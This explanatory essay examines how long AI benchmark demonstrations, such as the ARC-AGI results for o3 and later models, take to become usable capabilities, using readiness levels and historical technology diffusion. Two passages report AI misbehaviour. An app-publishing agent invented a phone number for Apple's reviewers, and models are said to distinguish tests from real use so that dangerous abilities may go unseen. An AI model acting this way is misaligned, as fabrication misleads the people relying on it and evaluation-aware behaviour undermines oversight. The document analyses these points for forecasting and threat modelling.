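# How long AI capability demonstrations take to become deployed real-world capabilities

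## What counts as a demonstration and what counts as deployment

The lag between demonstration and deployment is the time between an artificial intelligence (AI) system first doing a task and people elsewhere being able to obtain and use that ability. It can last decades or be close to zero, and occasionally people have the ability before anyone has noticed that it exists. Forecasters study the lag to estimate when a test result will lead to economic change. Threat modellers, who estimate what criminals or hostile states could do and when, need it to judge how soon a dangerous ability will reach those groups.

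The lag between demonstration and deployment also matters to governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A longer lag makes waiting less risky. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that a good early demonstration gives institutions time to prepare, because the spread of AI trails its raw abilities.

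Much of the evidence about AI abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules for comparing systems. Kapoor and colleagues explain that scores can overstate or understate a system's abilities. Developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, so a high score may not carry over to real work. A low score may only mean that the system ran into a login puzzle or usage limit unrelated to the skill being tested.

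A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can stop being one within months. Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface that the developer can monitor or shut off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's supervision. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models a few months behind the frontier.

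### Six stages

Between the laboratory and the wider world lie six stages:

1. Laboratory success: the system does the task at least once inside the organisation that built it.
2. Public demonstration: the developer or an outside tester publishes evidence of a success.
3. Outside access: people who do not work for the developer can use the system for their own purposes.
4. Dependable performance: the system succeeds often enough, and cheaply enough, for a user to plan around it.
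5. Adoption: people and organisations take the system up in their ordinary work. The spread of adoption across all of them is diffusion.
6. Effect: the use shows up in something measurable, such as output, wages, stolen money or deaths.

A demonstration is a documented case of a system doing a task at least once, under conditions its testers chose. A deployed capability is one that people outside the test can obtain and use for their own purposes, at a stated reliability and cost. It doesn't have to be widely adopted, so a working tool that only one fraud gang ever uses still counts as a deployed capability.

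A lag can be measured only after someone names the stages at which it starts and ends. Two figures from early 2026 show how easily people can discuss different stages without realizing it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than the personal computer had. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, expect the diffusion of existing AI technology to take another five to ten years, even within business alone. These can both be right, because the 700 million includes everyone who uses such a system for anything, while Chollet and colleagues had in mind the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried that mode.

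The stages can happen out of order. A developer's own staff can use a new model for weeks before anyone else hears of it, so some adoption can come before the public demonstration. Outside access often comes before dependable performance. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 models in December 2025, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) advised customers to double-check the answers for anything critical. The same announcement included the models' test scores, so the public demonstration and outside access happened on the same day. Usually only the developer knows the date of laboratory success, so most published lags are measured from the public demonstration and understate the full interval by an unknown amount.

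### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no partial credit. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. Language models scored far lower for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

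On 20 December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation announced results for a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the public could not yet use. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with six samples per puzzle the preview solved 75.7% of 100 puzzles held back from the public. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it solved 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison.

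The two runs cost about $26 and $4,560 a puzzle on ARC Prize's current figures, compared with about $5 for a person. The figures for the runs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize counted the tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) and multiplied by the price of a model that was on sale. The expensive run used 57 million tokens a puzzle, which at $80 per million comes to $4,560. Other stand-in prices gave very different results. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported in spring 2025 that the estimate had risen from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000.

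The o3 model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was worse at solving the puzzles than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a ranking. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and not trained directly on the puzzles. It also ran with less computing power than the preview. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, the preview still held the top score by a wide margin when GPT-5 came out that August.

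Outsiders closed part of the gap using models already on sale. In 2025 Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each wrote a program that has a model propose solutions, tests them on the example grids and revises the best ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists both programs above the preview's cheaper run. In November Google's Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched that run, according to figures in a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Three weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro beat the expensive run, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives a still higher score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at a sixth of GPT-5.2 Pro's cost.

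| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | Could outsiders use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | No |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | No |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | 53% | Not stated | Yes |
| 2025 | Berman's program | 79.6% | $8.42 | Yes |
| 2025 | Pang's program | 77.1% | $2.56 | Yes |
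| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | Yes |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | Yes |

The lag from public demonstration to outside access was 117 days if any product named o3 counts, but that product did not match the ability demonstrated. It took about eleven months for a model roughly equal to the preview's cheaper run to go on sale, and a model that beat the expensive run was on sale within 356 days. Before the end of 2025, a buyer could get the cheaper run's score for less than the $5 it cost to pay a person. This bears out ARC Prize's guess at the time of the preview that such abilities would compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

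An expensive demonstration makes the later fall in cost look larger. Between the expensive run and GPT-5.2 Pro, the cost fell roughly 390-fold in a year, a figure that both OpenAI and ARC Prize have publicised. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of that fall to newer systems running fewer attempts in parallel. The table supports this explanation, since the cost fell closer to 50-fold between the cheaper run and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks typically drops five- to tenfold a year, though it dropped 31-fold for the highest scores on one set of hard science questions.

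An equal score may also no longer mean an equal ability. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that recent frontier models were trained on large amounts of ARC-style material. Its evidence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) includes a Gemini 3 transcript in which the model used ARC's own numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. Some of the apparent fall in the cost of the preview's general ability may therefore come from practice on this kind of puzzle. The example also provides no evidence about adoption or effect, because solving coloured grids is not a job.

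### Hard cases

Many tries, one success. Suppose a system succeeds on 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* of them is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 63% for a hundred attempts and above 99.99% for 1,024. The one success is a genuine demonstration, since the system did the task. But it tells an observer little about the next attempt, and for that reason Kapoor and colleagues want testers to publish success rates per dollar or per number of tries alongside the best result. Whether the ability is also deployed depends on what failure costs the user and whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer with automatic tests can throw away 99 bad answers. An intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm cannot. (The o3 preview did not have the programmer's luxury either: with two attempts allowed, it had to reduce its 1,024 samples to two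 answers at most.)

A staged demonstration is harder to judge because every demonstration involves some arranging. It should be judged by which parts of the task the system did itself. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but needed avoidable human help once, after it lost track of where some login details were stored. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for checking whether Apple had finished its review. Because the team published these details, readers can see that the agent did almost the entire job and where it went wrong. If a person had done the difficult step without disclosing it, the same app would have shown only that the agent could do the easy ones.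 When there is no record of how much people helped, it is sensible to conclude only that the system did some unknown part of the task.

Developers sometimes open a model only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The capability is then deployed only for partners who can use the model on their own problems, so a date for outside access has to be given for a specific group. Threat modellers care about when attackers get access, which may be much later than when partners do, or earlier than the developer intends if someone steals the model. Permission only to test a model is a weaker form of access. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview in December 2024, but it ran the puzzles at computing levels that OpenAI had specified and could not use the model for its own purposes.

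In the last case, demonstration follows deployment, because users sometimes find that a released model can do things its developer never showed. In 2022, researchers discovered that language models reason better when a prompt leads them to write out their steps. Outsiders had been using such models for two years by then. More recently, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, at $0.81 a puzzle. The company Poetiq then ran the model, without retraining it, in a harness, which is software that feeds a model its task and manages its attempts. Chollet and colleagues verified a score of 54% for this system at $31 a puzzle.

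The choice of harness can matter even more than that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the benchmark's interactive puzzles was 62.7% with a plain harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. A developer's score on release day is therefore a lower bound on what customers may later get out of the model. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. In that case, the lag from demonstration to deployment is negative, because outsiders have access to the ability before it is publicly demonstrated, and defenders learn of it only after attackers have had the chance to use it. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot then withdraw it.

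## Technology readiness levels and what they say about time

The six stages suit software that a company can release overnight. Engineers who build spacecraft and weapons use a finer scale, technology readiness levels (TRLs), for the stretch between a laboratory result and dependable use. The levels run from 1, an observed basic principle, to 9, a system proven in operation. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) traces the scale to NASA in the 1980s. The agency wanted to judge a technology's maturity before building it into a spacecraft, and to compare very different technologies on the same terms.

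The US Air Force adopted the levels in the 1990s. In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress, urged the whole Department of Defense to follow. The department endorsed the scale for major new programmes in 2001. By 2006 Congress was basing legislation on TRLs, according to training slides from ICEAA (2017), an association of cost estimators. The European Commission reworded the levels slightly for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. The European Space Agency uses them to judge the risk and cost of putting a technology on a mission, according to its *Assessment of technology readiness*. The wording has barely changed. In a version from MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, TRL 9 still means a system proven through successful missions.

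### The nine levels

The National Academies' *Definition of Technology Readiness Levels* reprints NASA's 2005 account of the evidence for each level. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) illustrates most of the levels with an imaginary aircraft radio.

| TRL | Evidence NASA asks for | GAO's radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports of a basic principle, with formulas or algorithms that describe it | An idea |
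| 2 | A concept for a particular application, with analysis or simulation | An idea |
| 3 | Laboratory proof that the critical function works | Tests of single elements, such as a circuit |
| 4 | A standalone prototype that works in the laboratory on full-scale problems or data | No example |
| 5 | Thorough tests of a prototype in a representative environment | Hand-built parts, wired together on plywood |
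| 6 | A prototype that handles realistic full-scale problems, partly integrated with existing systems | A generic model that works in a laboratory |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale that works in the operational environment | A near-final radio aboard a stand-in aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system, fully integrated, with all its functions tested | The final radio in the cockpit of the intended aircraft |
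| 9 | Successful operation on real missions, with documentation and support in place | Several successful test missions |

The table shows that graders have some room for judgement. GAO's radio reaches TRL 6 while still in the laboratory, whereas NASA expects some integration with existing systems by that level.

A demonstration can happen anywhere from about TRL 3 to TRL 7, and dependable performance corresponds roughly to TRL 8 and 9. The scale does not include outside access. NASA does not release prototypes to the public, but an AI developer can release a model at any level. Adoption and effect, if they happen, come after TRL 9.

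### Whether a level predicts time

GAO's study is the most influential evidence that the levels predict anything. Its auditors asked the managers of 23 technologies to grade, in retrospect, how mature each had been when it entered a product or weapons programme. Four of the technologies came from Ford and Hughes, and 19 from five weapons programmes. GAO could report outcomes for four products:

| Product | TRLs of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
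|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-armour munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on only four products. GAO chose the commercial firms because they were good at this, and the managers assigned the grades after they knew the outcomes. GAO also notes that changes in funding and scope hurt the Comanche programme. A comparison within that programme is more convincing, because it holds the customer and the budget fixed. The engine and rotor, which started at TRL 5, caused few problems. The integrated avionics and the infrared sensor started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had got past TRL 5.

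GAO recommended that the Pentagon wait for roughly TRL 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. That advice is about the risk of a project going wrong. The dated histories in the same study show that a technology's level is a poor guide to how long it will take to be ready for use. Ford's voice controls were between TRL 3 and TRL 5 from 1983 to 1993. Then processors became fast enough and memory cheap enough, Ford found that drivers wanted the feature, and the technology reached TRL 8 in two years. A new submarine periscope was at TRL 5 in 1991, after tests on land, and reached TRL 9 in sea trials in 1992 and 1993.

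A 1999 study for NASA by Peisen and colleagues comes closer to measuring the lag. They asked NASA staff how many years each of 19 aeronautical technologies took to move from one level to the next. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) reprint the answers in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*. Twelve of the technologies have figures for all eight steps, and the times below are the sums of those figures.

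| Technology | Years from TRL 1 to 6 | Years from TRL 6 to 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Movement Advisor (airport software) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Runway grooves | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Particle imaging velocimetry | 12.0 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| Supercritical wing | 5.5 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Tiltrotor aircraft | 28.0 | 19.0 | 47.0 |
| Median of all twelve | 7.0 | 5.4 | 14.4 |

A prototype that had already worked in a realistic setting typically needed about five more years, with a range of one to 19. The two air-traffic software tools in the set, Direct-To and the Surface Movement Advisor, took 1.6 and 2.1 years to reach TRL 6. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that AI, being software, would mature quickly.

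The data have serious weaknesses. They come from people's memories, and Peisen and colleagues smoothed some answers when people could not recall a date. One technology, a graphite-fibre bushing for jet engines, has exactly 1.9 years for every step, which looks like a total divided by eight. The sample also contains only technologies that reached at least TRL 6, so it provides no information about the chance that a technology never arrives, which a forecaster needs as much as the delay.

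El-Khoury and Kenley found that, up to TRL 5, technologies that got through one step quickly tended to get through the next one quickly too, with a correlation of 0.91 between the second step and the third. The steps after TRL 6 showed almost no consistent relation to the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest this may be because researchers hand the technology over around then to the people who build the operational system. If the same holds for AI, rapid laboratory results are weak evidence that deployment will be rapid.

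They also found that uncertainty about the remaining time falls sharply at TRL 6, from a standard deviation of more than ten years to 5.6, and took this as support for GAO's threshold. But nearly all of the fall comes from the tiltrotor, which spent 22 years between TRL 5 and TRL 6. Without it, the standard deviation falls only from about 4.6 years to 4.4. Their best forecasting method, which used a technology's own history, had a median error 15% lower than quoting the median time for each step. Because this method might have been fitting quirks of a small sample, they advised managers to stay with the median for now.

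The NASA times may not be specific to aeronautics. *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) compared them with the times for technologies that the US Department of Energy developed to stabilise nuclear materials, and concluded that the two were very similar. However, the comparison was not fully independent. The nuclear projects used a different maturity scale, so the researchers tried 33 ways of converting it to TRLs and favoured those that made the two sets of times hardest to tell apart.

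Dubos and colleagues asked a narrower question, about schedules. They took 28 NASA programmes and calculated how far each had overrun its first estimate:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) ÷ first estimate

Average slippage was 78% for programmes that began at TRL 4, 57% at TRL 5, 20% at TRL 6, 19% at TRL 7 and 7% at TRL 8. At those rates, a five-year plan takes almost nine years from TRL 4 and about five years and four months from TRL 8. A curve on which slippage falls by 43% per level explains 94% of the variation in the averages.

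Programmes varied widely around these averages, and at every level, including TRL 4, at least one finished almost on time. El-Khoury and Kenley report that when the risk analyst Edmund Conrow repeated calculations the group published in 2008, correcting for the small number of data points, he got 52% for one result and 2% for another. Conrow returned to the group's claims about TRL and schedule risk in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011). Slippage also measures bad planning rather than total time, so a programme that plans for 20 years and takes 20 has a very long lag but no slippage.

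### Two versions for AI

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, rewrote the scale for companies that build products on machine learning. They found NASA's process excessive for most software but thought that the usual alternative, in which teams rush a model from test data to customers, was worse. Their scale, MLTRL, starts at Level 0, where a team has only ideas and mathematics. A technology moves up after a review, and the reviewers change as it climbs:

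- At Level 0 the head of the research team checks the ideas, and at Level 1 fellow researchers check small experiments on sample data.
- At Level 2 the team has to back up its claims with reproducible results, from simulations or public benchmarks.
- At Level 3 engineers join the review, and research code becomes a prototype.
- At Level 4 the technology has to work on real data from a possible use. Reviewers also look at privacy and security, and the team has to consider ethics.
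- At Level 5 a mixed group takes over from the researchers, and at Level 6 engineers bring the code up to the standard of a product.

The remaining levels lead to deployment and then monitoring. A high benchmark score, the kind of result that makes news, belongs at Level 2 on this scale.

Lavin and colleagues also expect technologies to move back to earlier levels, which they call a "switchback". At the end of Level 2, part of the work commonly moves on towards an application while another part returns to research. Projects often stop after Level 4 to wait for money or staff. Many die at Level 5, because managers struggle to find the resources to turn research into a product, and many teams skip that level altogether. Adding up the typical step times in the NASA data assumes that a technology passes through every level once and in order, so a project that loops back twice can take far longer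 than the total suggests. But a customer who rents a finished frontier model inherits much of the developer's early work and can start near Level 4, with a trial on real data.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre kept the original nine levels and added a second dimension. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo introduced the method in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues applied it to more cases in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (2022). They argue that a technology such as the cleaning robot has no single TRL. A robot that vacuums floors is at TRL 9 and is used in many homes. A robot that picks up objects, cleans under them and puts them back while children and pets run about is much less mature.

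A readiness-versus-generality chart plots TRL on the vertical axis against versions of a technology on the horizontal axis, ordered from narrow to general. Each version can do everything the previous one can. A steep drop suggests that the general version needs new research. A flat line at a middling level suggests that the obstacles are more likely to be safety, usability or public expectations. Both editions found high TRLs only for narrow abilities. Those ratings describe AI around 2020, before general-purpose chatbots, so they are more dated than the method.

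### Grading an agent that publishes apps

The method can be tried on the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store.

An assessor first names the ability, here turning a written description into a published app, and arranges versions of it from narrow to general. The amount of human help the system needs is a fair basis for this order, since the Joint Research Centre uses the standard levels of driving automation for cars. The assessor then finds the best performer for each version, because rivals copy digital technology quickly and an average would soon be out of date. Finally, the assessor compares the evidence with the definition of each readiness level and gives a range where the evidence is unclear.

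| Version of the ability | TRL | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code for a simple app, which a person checks and submits | 9 | Programmers use such tools in their ordinary work |
| Also submits the app, with a person on call | 7 | The agent did this once, in the real App Store |
| Does the same for simple apps in general, without help | 6 or 7 | The agent needed help with login details and invented a phone number |
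| Does the same for any app, and maintains it for years | At least 3 | The simple case is a proof of concept, but one run cannot support a higher grade |

All but the first of these grades are minimums, because each rests on a single published run and another team may have done better. The second row also shows why NASA's five-year median should not be applied to software. To reach TRL 8, the agent would need a good record over many apps. Fifty more runs at the original price would cost about $50,000, which is less than it costs to move a helicopter up a level.

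### Where the scale fits AI badly

A TRL is only a rank. El-Khoury and Kenley, following Conrow, point out that the letters A to I would do just as well, so subtracting or averaging levels has no mathematical meaning. (Dubos and colleagues averaged them anyway, weighted by cost.) Conrow tried to repair this by asking experts to compare the levels in pairs and fitting a curve to their answers:

adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

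On this curve, the step from TRL 8 to TRL 9 is as large as the whole climb from TRL 1 to TRL 6, but in the NASA data the step took a median of one year and the climb took seven. According to slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, GPS took 21.4 years to reach TRL 8 and only 1.3 more to reach TRL 9. A forecaster can avoid this mismatch by treating the levels as names for events and measuring the years between those events.

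A general model also has no single operating environment. GAO could say what TRL 7 meant for its hypothetical radio because the radio was going into an aircraft. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a driverless train, which may be ready for an underground line but not for an ordinary railway. Their charts therefore grade an ability in a stated setting, so one language model can have a dozen grades at once. But the charts can only cover settings that someone has thought of, and customers put models to uses that nobody had listed, some of which may be dangerous.

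*Technology Readiness Levels* (2010), an explainer about the NASA scale, uses the space shuttle's fuel cells to show how updates are graded. The cells were at TRL 9, but an engineer's idea for a major improvement would start at TRL 1 while the old design kept its grade. AI developers replace their models every few months, and OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one that had been tested. The rule seems too strict for AI, because it would keep any frontier model from ever reaching TRL 9, even though a new model usually does the same job through the same interface and its users can rerun their old tests in hours. An updated model could reasonably go back to TRL 7 for a given use until it has passed those tests. The old version keeps its grade only while people can still get it. People who have downloaded an open-weight model will still have it, but access to other models depends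 on the developer.

Even a technology that has truly reached TRL 9 may not be adopted. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at TRL 8 because it cost too much. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready For Prime Time?* describes three technologies that reached TRL 6 but never made it onto a new aircraft: drag-reducing grooves called riblets, coatings that insects don't stick to, and active control of airflow. The team that studied them blamed qualities that the TRL assessment had left out, such as how well riblets wear and whether regulators could certify the airflow system. The US Department of Energy has a supplementary scale for such obstacles, called adoption readiness levels. It covers whether a product is worth its price, whether a market and supply chain exist, and whether regulators and the public will accept it. For an AI system in a hospital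 or a bank, adoption readiness may be a better guide than TRL to the delay before deployment.

Misuse may begin sooner, because TRL 8 exists to give buyers proof that the finished system works before they rely on it, and a criminal doesn't need formal proof. Even careful, lawful users sometimes skip this level. The nuclear technologies that Crépin and colleagues studied went into operation as one-off prototypes after a safety review, and never rose above TRL 7. For someone who wants to misuse a model, the wait may therefore end at TRL 6 or 7, and the later years in the NASA data would not apply. How much shorter the wait is depends on how serious a failure would be for the criminal. A fraudster sending thousands of messages can use a prototype, but an intruder who has to avoid alarms needs reliability close to TRL 8 and has to test for it privately.

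## How long other technologies took to come into use

The NASA step times end once a technology has worked on real missions, so they leave out adoption and effect. Economists and historians have timed those later stages for dozens of technologies. Their main averages range from 17 to 47 years, partly because each study measures between different starting and ending events.

### First use in a country

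The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, counts the years from a technology's invention to its first use in a particular country. The average gap was almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and less than 20 for the mobile phone, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of WIPO's 2026 report. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022.

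*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), the working paper behind the chapter, estimated these waits for 31 technologies across 139 countries and found an overall average of 41 years. It extended the data and method of the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, whose 2008 paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average of 47 years for 15 technologies, with a standard deviation of 39 years. The published version of that paper, from 2010, gives an average of 45 years.

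| Technology | Start of the clock | Average wait (years) | Middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 9 to 91 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954, laboratory cell | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Electric cars | 1973, prototype | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G networks | 2009, commercial launch | 2 | −1 to 4 |

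Nobody used 4G a year before it existed. The negative figure appears because these waits are estimates from a model, which works backwards from how use of a technology grew:

y(t) = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the wait from invention to first use. The last term climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country where growth in use is still slowing sharply must have started using the technology recently. Fink and colleagues kept the 57% of estimates that were statistically precise and that did not put first use more than ten years before the invention.

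The table also mixes two kinds of starting date. The figure for 4G starts at its first commercial sale, which leaves out its years of development, while the figures for solar power and electric cars start at a prototype. This explains some of the contrast between digital and green technologies, though WIPO is surely right that a lack of charging points also delayed electric cars.

### The S-shaped curve

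First use says nothing about how many people follow. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that hybrid corn spread across American farmland slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. WIPO explains the slow start by people waiting to see how early users fare. Growth speeds up as prices fall and doubts fade, and it tails off when only the reluctant and the hard to reach are left. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is the logistic:

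share(t) = S ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

S is the final share of users, r is the speed of adoption, and m is the year in which the share reaches half of S. Going from 10% to 90% of S takes 4.4 ÷ r years. While the share is small, the curve is almost exponential and looks much the same whether S is 10% or 90%, so a forecaster can't work out S from the first few years of data.

The S-curve describes diffusion without explaining it, and it doesn't distinguish heavy users from occasional ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the S shape disappears once the amount of use is included. Surveys that ask firms only whether they use AI also fail to separate heavy use from occasional use.

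### From prototype to ordinary use

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measured how long 13 energy and consumer technologies took to get from the first laboratory test of a prototype to 20% of their peak number in use in a leading market. The median was 32 years. The shortest time was 20 years, for the flat-screen LCD television, and the longest was 69, for the car.

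The data also include the date each product first went on sale, which makes them the closest historical match to the lag between demonstration and outside access. The median time to first sale was 18 years, and the range was 5 to 37 years.

| Technology | Average wait for first use in a country (Fink and colleagues) | Prototype to first sale (Gross and colleagues) | Prototype to 20% of peak use (Gross and colleagues) |
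|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39 | 23 | 69 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 13 | 29 |
| Wind power | 23 | 22 | 40 |
| Solar power | 56 | 37 | 55 |

The car's 69-year lag surprised Gross and colleagues, since Americans adopted cars quickly in the early twentieth century. But the number of vehicles in the United States kept growing until at least 2014, when it reached 258 million, and it did not reach a fifth of that until 1954. The long lag is mostly a result of later growth in population and incomes. The lag also depends on the starting date. For wind power, Gross and colleagues count from 1957, while Fink and colleagues count from 1978, when the first reliable multi-megawatt turbine appeared.

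Products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years to reach 20% of peak use, compared with 35.5 years for products that had to create a market and 43 years for ways of generating electricity. Each group has only four or five members, but the order makes sense. A new television can use the old one's socket and broadcasts, while power stations need replacing only after decades.

### Medicine

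The often-quoted figure of 17 years for medical research to reach patients comes from papers that measured different things, so their agreement is a coincidence. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found these differences. Balas and Bohen added together the lengths of separate stages, taken from several studies, to get from original research to use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. Wratschko's figures for the time from discovery to sale of a drug average 12 years, and 17 is the top of the range.

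According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) studied 32 treatments that a paper with at least 1,000 citations had claimed to be effective. The median time from the first description of a treatment to that paper was 24 years, and the middle half took 14 to 44 years. These figures don't show when doctors started using a treatment, which may have been before or after the paper appeared. The review also criticises the citation rule for favouring common diseases and leaving out successes such as bone marrow transplants.

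The 24-year figure is also hard to use as a base rate because it varies with the kind of treatment. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes a median of 44 years for treatments that later studies wholly or partly refuted and 17 for the rest. Some of the refuted treatments, such as vitamin E for heart disease, were old substances for which someone had recently made an inflated claim. Measuring from a later stage gives a much shorter time. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* found an average of about nine years from the first human trial to a recommendation for 22 new cancer interventions in German guidelines.

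### Why factories gained little from electricity for decades

The economic historian Paul David studied the longest stage, from a working technology to a measurable effect on the economy. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats his finding that in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. This growth is close to a logistic S-curve. A curve through 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1919, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 82% for 1929.

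Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Half of factory power was already electric before this faster growth began.

David and Wright attribute the delay to the way factories had used steam. Heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Owners whose plants still worked had little reason to scrap them, so many added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" kept the old layout and most of its drawbacks.

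The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could alter one department without stopping the others. A firm usually needed a new building to get these gains, and many built one only in the 1920s, when investment was booming and electricity from the big utilities had become much cheaper.

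It is less certain how much of the surge was due to electricity. David and Wright partly credit the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but expensive labour and cheap power were both common to these industries. The industries that electrified most also tended to gain most in output per unit of capital, which is better evidence for electricity's role. Still, the forty-year delay depended on wages, interest in new building and the price of power, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of general-purpose technologies.

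### Two fast cases

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped a fission bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years later. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. Vaccines had typically taken more than ten years to develop.

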